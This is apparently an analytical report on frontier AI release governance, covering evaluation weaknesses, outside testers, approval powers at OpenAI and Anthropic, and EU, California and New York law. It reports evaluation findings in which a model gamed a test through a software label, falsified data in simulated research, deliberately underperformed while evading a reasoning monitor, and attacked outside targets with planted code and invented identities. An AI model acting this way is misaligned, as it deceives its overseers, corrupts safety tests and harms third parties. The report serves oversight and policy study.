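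The problem is worse when outsiders can't check a fix. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its external red-teamers had confirmed the fix. But the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A sign-off should name the exact version that passed the retest, and a later change to the safeguards should reopen it.

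Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a leaky test can make it look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. The company also retired a biology test after some interim versions of the model used a label in the test's software, containing the words "single_true", to work out how many answers were correct. Someone has to read the transcripts to catch such errors, because the scores don't reveal them.

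A growing problem is that models recognise tests. At one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of Apollo's runs, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 51%. Astra also misbehaved much less than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had so little time.

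OpenAI tried to control for this in its replay of past coding tasks by removing the cases in which either model had written that it might be in a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This control helps, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down, and Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A commentator on the forum LessWrong argued in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that some of the apparent improvements in Astra's behaviour may be warning signs.

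OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide its abilities. When told to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 85% to 69%. When testers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning identified fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such underperformance reliably. The experiment is not evidence that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to, but a low capability score from a model with this skill is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older model. In its framework, OpenAI suggests assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability if testers can't overcome the problem.

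Finally, the thresholds often come from judgment. For three of Astra's four tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI chose the threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting it was difficult. In the fourth, the model predicts how changes to a virus shell used in gene therapy affect its assembly. Astra scored 0.528, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600. A threshold of 0.500 would have been equally defensible, and Astra would have exceeded it. The hacking threshold is defined in words rather than as a number, and refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI classified Astra as Critical after its experts watched it break into a browser and an operating system, although the security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests.

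These decisions require judgment, but a company can decide in advance what to do when test results are inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't established that the model crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it applied the stronger protections because it couldn't rule it out. Samadi describes this as making uncertainty part of the release decision. A company that waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards benefits from testing badly, but under a rule like Anthropic's, weak tests lead to more safeguards.

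### What outside testers were given

Outside testers can find what a company's own staff have overlooked, and they have less to gain from a launch. But their results depend on what the company lets them see and for how long. For Astra, OpenAI described these arrangements:

| Tester | Access and time | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to the model and its written reasoning, with "a limited amount of testing time" for the work on monitoring | Astra attacked outside targets in simulated hacking tests, and has abilities that could help it evade monitors |
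| Apollo Research | Near-final version for three days, two of them with high-volume access and visible reasoning | Little falsified data, but frequent awareness of being in a test |
| SecureBio | Pre-release version, a version trained not to refuse, and two versions with safeguards | Record scores on virology troubleshooting, and stronger refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Irregular | Isolated environments without internet access | Solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
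| Four private red-teaming firms | A test interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The UK institute's results were the least comfortable for OpenAI. Its testers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, so Astra could do no real damage. In some runs, it tried to slip malicious code into outside software projects. In one case, it first invented identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

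Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the results are much less worrying. When OpenAI published the card, the institute was still investigating and had been unable to finish testing how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks. An approver therefore had an alarming result that was not yet explained and incomplete evidence about monitoring.

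None of this could block the launch by itself. OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside testing, and arranges it "when available and feasible". The findings then go to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI describes independent expert opinions as one part of the evidence the group considers. An outside tester can make a release harder to justify, especially if its findings become public, but the release doesn't require its approval.

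Publishing an outside evaluation can also require the company's approval. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 because it drew on sensitive information. METR noted that no other report on its website had required this kind of approval. A company may have good reason to remove security secrets, but readers can't easily tell whether it has also removed criticism.

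OpenAI began a different arrangement on November 16, 2026, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo, METR and two research groups, Transluce and Goodfire, will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who work inside the company could avoid some of the problems of a three-day test of a near-final model if they get access early enough for their findings to change the release.

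## Who can approve, delay or refuse a release

After the testers report, the release depends on a few people. Some can only recommend a delay, while others can order one or cancel a release that the company has already approved. The table compares these powers at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

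| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | In-house experts, who draft the Risk Report |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | No separate body. Staff criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too |
| Who decides? | The CEO or a person the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
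| Who can stop or reverse the decision? | The board can reverse it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The policy names nobody for ordinary cases. In some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve first |
| Who learns of it afterwards? | The committee can demand reports, and staff can request a summary | The board and the Trust, and at least 200 staff, who get the unredacted report |

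OpenAI's process applies to each deployment its framework covers. Anthropic's applies mainly to its periodic Risk Reports, although the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant deployment decisions.

### OpenAI's advisers and its CEO

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations about a launch but can't stop it. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, the CEO or the CEO's delegate makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. They can reject the group's recommendation or decide without its participation. The framework also says the group has no power to "filibuster", so if it asks for another month of tests, the CEO decides how long to wait.

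OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew, which OpenAI says is meant to bring in fresh perspectives without losing experience. But a member who objects to several launches can stay on only if the leaders who wanted those launches renew the term.

OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, so if the CEO overrules a warning, there is a record that the CEO received it. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. However, the framework doesn't expressly require the CEO to tell the board about a rejected recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but this power is most useful when members already know what to ask for.

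The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, although for a weight release it would have to act before publication.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds little about who decides on releases. It gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for EU purposes, then refers readers back to Appendix B.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee has more power than the April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes. That October, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders, under the control of the OpenAI nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. One was that the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, could require measures to reduce risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing the Delaware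 attorney general's statement, reported that these measures can include stopping the release of a new product. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27, also requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors who follow this rule can't accept a danger to avoid the cost of a late launch. But the rule is written for directors, and the go/no-go decision may be made by a delegate who isn't a director.

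The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and many others when the committee's requests for more data held up a model. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates, quotes the testimony. The group regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public but found this encouraging. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it found serious dangers or incomplete documentation.

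The same advocates doubt that the committee can supervise OpenAI closely. Its members are part-time directors, and the advocates found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. The committee's right to approve safety and security decisions rests on a contract that OpenAI hasn't published, so outsiders can't check which decisions the right covers or whether it would survive a stock market listing.

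Independence is another problem. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed a condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the corporation's board. In early September 2026, with less than two months left, Kolter was still the only such director. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is evidence against the strongest version of this view, but it doesn't show how the committee would act if a delay were very expensive.

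The Hugging Face break-in exposed a further difficulty: before the investigation, the committee's power to halt releases was of little use, because no release was planned. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that agents which should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Whether anyone told the committee is not public. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation of the incident.

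### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

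The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carried the denial above the original text and noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report. The two sides seem to agree that separate leaders now handle separate risks, but they disagree about whether the team still exists. Dylan Scandinaro, who led the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

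The Safety Advisory Group still determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the CEO still decides what to do. The article overstated the formal change when it argued that a named team once decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold and that people inside the teams shipping the product now do. But the reported reorganisation could affect the evidence the group receives, since specialists in different teams may each miss a danger that combines their subjects, such as a model that hacks a laboratory's ordering system to obtain a pathogen.

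The article also gave the case for spreading assessors across engineering teams: a central team can file warnings and forget them, while an assessor who sits with the engineers can get a flaw fixed the same day. But that assessor may find it harder to tell those colleagues that their model isn't ready. Reporting to a common head of safety could reduce this pressure if that person also controls the assessors' pay and promotion. OpenAI hasn't said whether its head of safety does.

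### Anthropic's two approvers

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, must both approve each Risk Report. In-house experts write the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The CEO and the officer then receive the draft with this feedback and decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development plans. Anthropic's policy has no rule for breaking a tie. Under a literal reading, a report that only one of them approves hasn't passed, which would give the officer a veto over the CEO. The strength of that veto depends on who can remove the officer, which the policy doesn't specify.

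After approving a report, the two must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. Directors can therefore see what the company's own experts criticised as well as the version the CEO approved, but only after the decision has been made.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the order changes and both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This is because Anthropic would be arguing that its own models add comparatively little to an industry-wide AI risk it admits is high, and a company under competitive pressure could make that argument about almost any model. The weak point is that the policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy in general,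 so one of the two people whose power the rule limits may decide whether it applies.

These judgments carry more weight than they did under Anthropic's earlier policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An approver could compare the safeguards with a required standard. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated many of the standards as recommendations for the whole industry because it can't promise to meet them alone, and each Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This gives the CEO and the officer more room to release a model and leaves anyone who disagrees with fewer firm requirements to cite.

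Outside reviewers are meant to offset some of this discretion. Anthropic must get at least one external review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". The CEO, the officer, the board and the Trust can each judge the redactions significant, so the CEO can't prevent a review by disagreeing. In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to request a review of any Risk Report and the duty to approve the choice of reviewer, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

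The reviewing organisation and its staff on the review must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the staff must have no close personal relationship with anyone there. The reviewers can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information, but they can't block a release. Anthropic sends them the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the model may be in use before they finish. The company says it will try to get reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider the report.

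### Google and the other developers

The other large developers' safety frameworks are less specific about who can refuse a release. The table is based on the 2025 versions, so some details may have changed.

| Company | Version | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and/or Google's Trust & Compliance Council |
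| Microsoft | February 2025 | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Senior leadership, after a report to the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel |
| Meta | February 2025 | Senior decision-makers, who review the work of researchers |
| xAI | August 2025 | No single approver. The company planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger |

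The Future of Life Institute said in July 2026 that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment. The 2025 wording supports the criticism. It required approval of the company's plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold, so somebody could refuse. But because it used "such as" and "and/or", readers can't tell which council had to approve the plan, whether one approval was enough, or what would happen if two councils disagreed. Google may have settled these questions internally. An engineer with an urgent objection or an investigator after an accident would need to know the answers.

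Microsoft's framework was clearer about who decides. The officers receive a written recommendation, which must argue that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and they make the final decision. Amazon named people by job title, but one of them runs the team that built the model and has the most to gain from releasing it. At xAI, a risk owner was to be responsible for reducing a danger, but that responsibility does not necessarily include the authority to stop a launch.

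### The Deployment Safety Board

An approval right fails if a team can launch without asking. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the tests without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to prevent a wider rollout after it found out.

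Microsoft initially replied that the tests had used no OpenAI models. Its spokesman said the company had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with the approval of a predecessor to the board. Microsoft later corrected this account, confirming that some small tests had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

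A second dispute concerned what the safety board had approved. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had cleared three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had cleared only one. The directors learned about the India test around the same time, when an employee stopped one of them leaving a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman later told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought another model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not confirm this.

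These accounts come largely from people who had fallen out with Altman, and they don't establish whether he misled colleagues or was mistaken. Either way, the directors relied on the chief executive's word for what a safety body had decided. With a shared register of approvals, Toner could have found the answer to her question quickly. A technical control would have gone further by preventing any model version from reaching users without its own approval in the register.

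### What staff can see and where they can object

The director who heard about the India test did so by chance. OpenAI and Anthropic now both give employees more regular ways to see the evidence and object.

OpenAI employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with highly sensitive information removed, though they must first know that a review is happening. They can also report suspected violations of the framework, or concerns about how the company is implementing it, and OpenAI promises to investigate as appropriate.

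Anthropic sends its reports to staff without waiting for requests. At least 200 employees get the complete Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff got the complete report. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and it needed to protect very sensitive information that was relevant to its risk assessment. With 200 readers, a bad result would still be hard to hide. But the policy doesn't specify how the company chooses them, and a group made up mostly of managers would be less likely to ask awkward questions than one that included the testers.

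Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that proved unfounded, and hears promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect staff against retaliation for reporting, and promises that no contract will stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In early 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help employees who are unsure and don't want to accuse anyone.

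Outsiders check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Such checks tend to find problems like those the company reported in its 2024 review of its first year under the policy. One set of evaluations had finished three days late and, more seriously, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques.

Reporting channels work best when somebody has broken a rule, but a tester who thinks the CEO has accepted too much risk may have no violation to report. In that case, Anthropic's practice of forwarding internal feedback to the board and the Trust is probably more useful than its hotline, because they receive the objection along with the report. OpenAI records the advisory group's reasoning, but its framework contains no promise to forward individual objections.

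Neither kind of channel helps if the people who see a warning don't recognise it as one. After the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

### Veto or advice

A safety body can have the power to stop a release, or it can advise one person who decides and answers for the result. Which is better depends largely on how much harm a bad release would do compared with a needless delay.

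Suppose that 5 of every 100 release candidates are dangerous. A single decision-maker wrongly approves 30% of the dangerous ones and wrongly holds back 10% of the safe ones, which results in 1.5 dangerous releases and 9.5 needless delays. The company then gives a second, equally accurate reviewer a veto. If the two make mistakes independently, both miss the danger in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of dangerous models, and at least one holds back 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of safe models. This results in about 0.45 dangerous releases and 18 needless delays, so the veto prevents roughly one dangerous release and adds eight or nine delays.

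With these invented numbers, a veto is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless delay. That is easily true for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but not for one that sometimes formats a spreadsheet badly. As with overlapping safeguards, a veto helps less if both people rely on the same review file.

One argument for a single accountable decider is that when several people must sign, each may look less carefully because the others are looking too, and each can blame the others after an accident. A body that can refuse but doesn't answer for lost customers, or for the users a better model would have helped, may also refuse too often. DORA's findings about approval boards support this view, at least for software that teams can quickly repair. Some decisions also can't wait for a committee, such as whether to approve an urgent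 repair to a broken safeguard. OpenAI's advisory group has a fast track for such repairs.

When one person at an AI company decides whether to approve a release, it is usually the CEO or someone who works for the CEO. That person feels the effects of a delay immediately, in lost revenue and ground lost to competitors, whereas a rare disaster may never happen and would mostly harm strangers. Holding the person accountable afterwards does little to offset this pressure to release if the harm is irreversible.

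People who can veto a release still face this pressure if the CEO can replace them. If OpenAI let its advisory group block launches but kept the one-year appointments, members would have a strong reason to object only in the worst cases. The Safety and Security Committee is better placed because its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but it meets part-time and depends on the company for information.

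A company could combine the two approaches by letting its safety group suspend a launch instead of forbidding it. To end the suspension, the CEO would have to send written reasons, with the group's objection, to directors who don't work for the company, who would have a fixed time to intervene. The CEO would remain accountable for ordinary releases, and an overly cautious refusal would delay a launch by days. For a weight release or a model above a critical threshold, where nobody can undo a mistake, a stronger rule would require those directors' approval before launch, as Anthropic already does when its case rests heavily on marginal risk.

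## Legal review and government checks

Before a launch, lawyers and compliance staff must determine what the company has to publish or file and whether any official could block the release. They spend most of their time on the paperwork, because most AI law requires developers to disclose their safety decisions but lets developers make those decisions themselves. Bans seemed unlikely until June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using.

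### A launch calendar

Suppose the invented company has grown. It earned more than $500 million last year and has trained its next model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which makes it a "large frontier developer" in both California and New York. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice. It plans to give a few American businesses access to the model from February 8, 2027, and to launch it to the public in the US and Europe on February 22. Its lawyers could work from this calendar.

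| Stage | Date | What the company does | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | From January 1 | Keeps a disclosure statement on file in New York and pays its share of the regulator's costs | New York's RAISE Act: a ban on operating without the filing |
| Before | January 9 | Gives the US government access, if it offers the full 30 days | Executive Order 14409: voluntary |
| Before | February 8 | Publishes a transparency report | California's SB 53 and RAISE: duty to publish |
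| Before | February 8 | Approves its safety framework, then sends it to the EU's AI Office within five business days | EU Code: duty to notify |
| At release | February 22 | Finishes a full risk assessment and judges the risks acceptable | EU Code: duty not to proceed otherwise |
| At release | February 22 | Sends the AI Office a Model Report | EU Code: duty to notify |
| After | March 15 | Sends the full Model Report, if it sent only an interim one at launch | EU Code: duty to notify |
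| After | Every three months | Sends the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | SB 53 and RAISE: duty to notify |
| After | August 22 | Updates the Model Report | EU Code: duty to notify |

The company also has to report serious incidents quickly, whenever they happen. It should deal with copyright and other questions about its training data long before this calendar begins.

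Under New York's definition, a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving red-teamers access therefore doesn't count as deployment, but the early access for American businesses probably does if they put the model to work. The transparency report would then be due two weeks before what the company considers the launch.

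### What developers must tell Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, is in this group. Companies can meet the duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code allows a company to develop, sell or use a model only if the company has determined that the model's risks are acceptable.

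The company writes the criteria and applies them itself. It has to define measurable risk tiers for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If the risks are too high, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and reassess the risks.

The company explains its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Safety and Security Model Report. The section on reasons for proceeding will probably be the most useful to a later investigator. In it, the company justifies accepting the risks, lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describes how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from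 each relevant test, so officials can check the scores against what the model did.

The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The office doesn't have to approve the report. A company that the office believes is acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials might therefore first see the detailed test results three weeks after launch.

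The Code also suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including those by outside evaluators. Apollo Research had far less time with GPT-6 Astra, only three days, although the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum and Apollo was only one of several testers.

Under the Code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for accepting the risks must complete a new full assessment and update the report before customers get the change. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models every six months. It can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it can do, what it tends to do and what its tools let it do) haven't changed. OpenAI's version of this promise is looser because it allows an exemption if the model's capabilities alone haven't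 materially changed. Giving an old model web access would end the Code's exemption but perhaps not OpenAI's, although OpenAI does promise a separate update if a new integration materially increases the risk.

A company can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the safe reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's benchmark scores can't be meaningfully higher than the older model's, and there must be no known difference in its behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A model that meets these conditions for every danger needs no outside evaluation, public summary or six-monthly updates. The company must still send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies.

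The invented company's quantised model would probably qualify if it refused attack requests as reliably as the original. The version that could run code and browse the web would not qualify, even with identical weights and test scores, because its tools create new ways to cause harm.

A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment. This should prevent a long series of exempt models from drifting away from the last one that was assessed. But the Code also accepts reference models that went on the market before it was published in July 2025, which never had to be assessed under it, unless there are other reasons to think their risks are unacceptable.

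### What developers must publish in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version closely follows California's law in many respects.

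Both laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires every frontier developer to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

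New York law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk too small for that framework may therefore still belong in the transparency report.

Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each large developer has to describe in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't include such a test, and its most similar passage is a list of reasons to update a Model Report under European law.

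It is unclear whether giving a model new tools requires a new report. The EU Code lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a report. New York's law mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" when it explains how to count a model's computing power, and the first two change the weights. A lawyer could argue that a model with new tools and the same weights is not a modified version. A cautious company would publish a new report anyway, since writing one is much cheaper than defending that argument in court.

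The fines are small relative to what large developers earn. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer earns more than $1 million a day, so delaying a launch could easily cost more than a fine.

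A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The attorney general can sue a company that promises a test before every launch and skips one, but would have little basis to sue if the company had said only that it "may" run tests.

Lawyers should check the launch announcement as carefully as the system card, because New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

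### Who could forbid a release

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission enforce them until August 2, 2026, so a company that filed a poor report in the first year risked little. Staffing may limit the Commission's use of its new powers. When the Code appeared, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

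California and New York mostly rely on penalties after the fact. An article in the December 2025 version of New York's law prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March amendment replaced that article with the transparency rules.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces the section with the one remaining ban, which prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, which helps the state find the people responsible for a dangerous model. The section sets no safety standard for the model, so the ban doesn't stop a developer with a current statement from releasing a dangerous one.

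*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. A later bill in the State Senate would amend the act again, so lawyers should recheck the text before each launch.

China comes closer to licensing. Under its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, the internet regulator reviews such a service before the public can use it. The review focuses on illegal and politically sensitive content, so a model with strong hacking abilities could pass it.

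### How OpenAI turns law into procedure

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to apply the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code. Although the Irish company is responsible for European releases, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the release decisions. The framework doesn't explain how the Irish directors could stop a release they thought too risky.

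OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning may no longer hold. They draw on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on outside experts "as available and appropriate".

Writing down those conditions can prevent a later mistake. The invented company released its coding assistant partly because a classifier read whole conversations and caught attacks split over several messages. An engineer might later propose a cheaper classifier that reads single messages, and see the change as routine cost-cutting. If the justification records the original classifier's role in the decision, the engineer will know that the change needs a new review.

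Proposals to change OpenAI's framework can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors "for oversight", a phrase that doesn't clearly give either body a veto. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the same deadline New York sets.

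Keeping two frameworks gives OpenAI a legal advantage. It has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes go beyond the law. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California would probably find it harder to penalise the company for failing to follow its own framework. The two aren't fully separate, though, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

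OpenAI's public text also seems to fall short of the Code's requirements on manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for it, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and gives tiers only for the other three risks. OpenAI thinks monitoring after launch is a better defence against manipulation than testing before launch, which is reasonable for influence campaigns that develop over months. The published document is only a summary, so the version the AI Office receives may contain the missing tiers.

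### The US interventions of 2026

The US government had no formal role in approving models when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, in April 2026, but the White House still intervened in how Anthropic deployed it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request from the White House, which had no specific authority to block a model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

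On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing.

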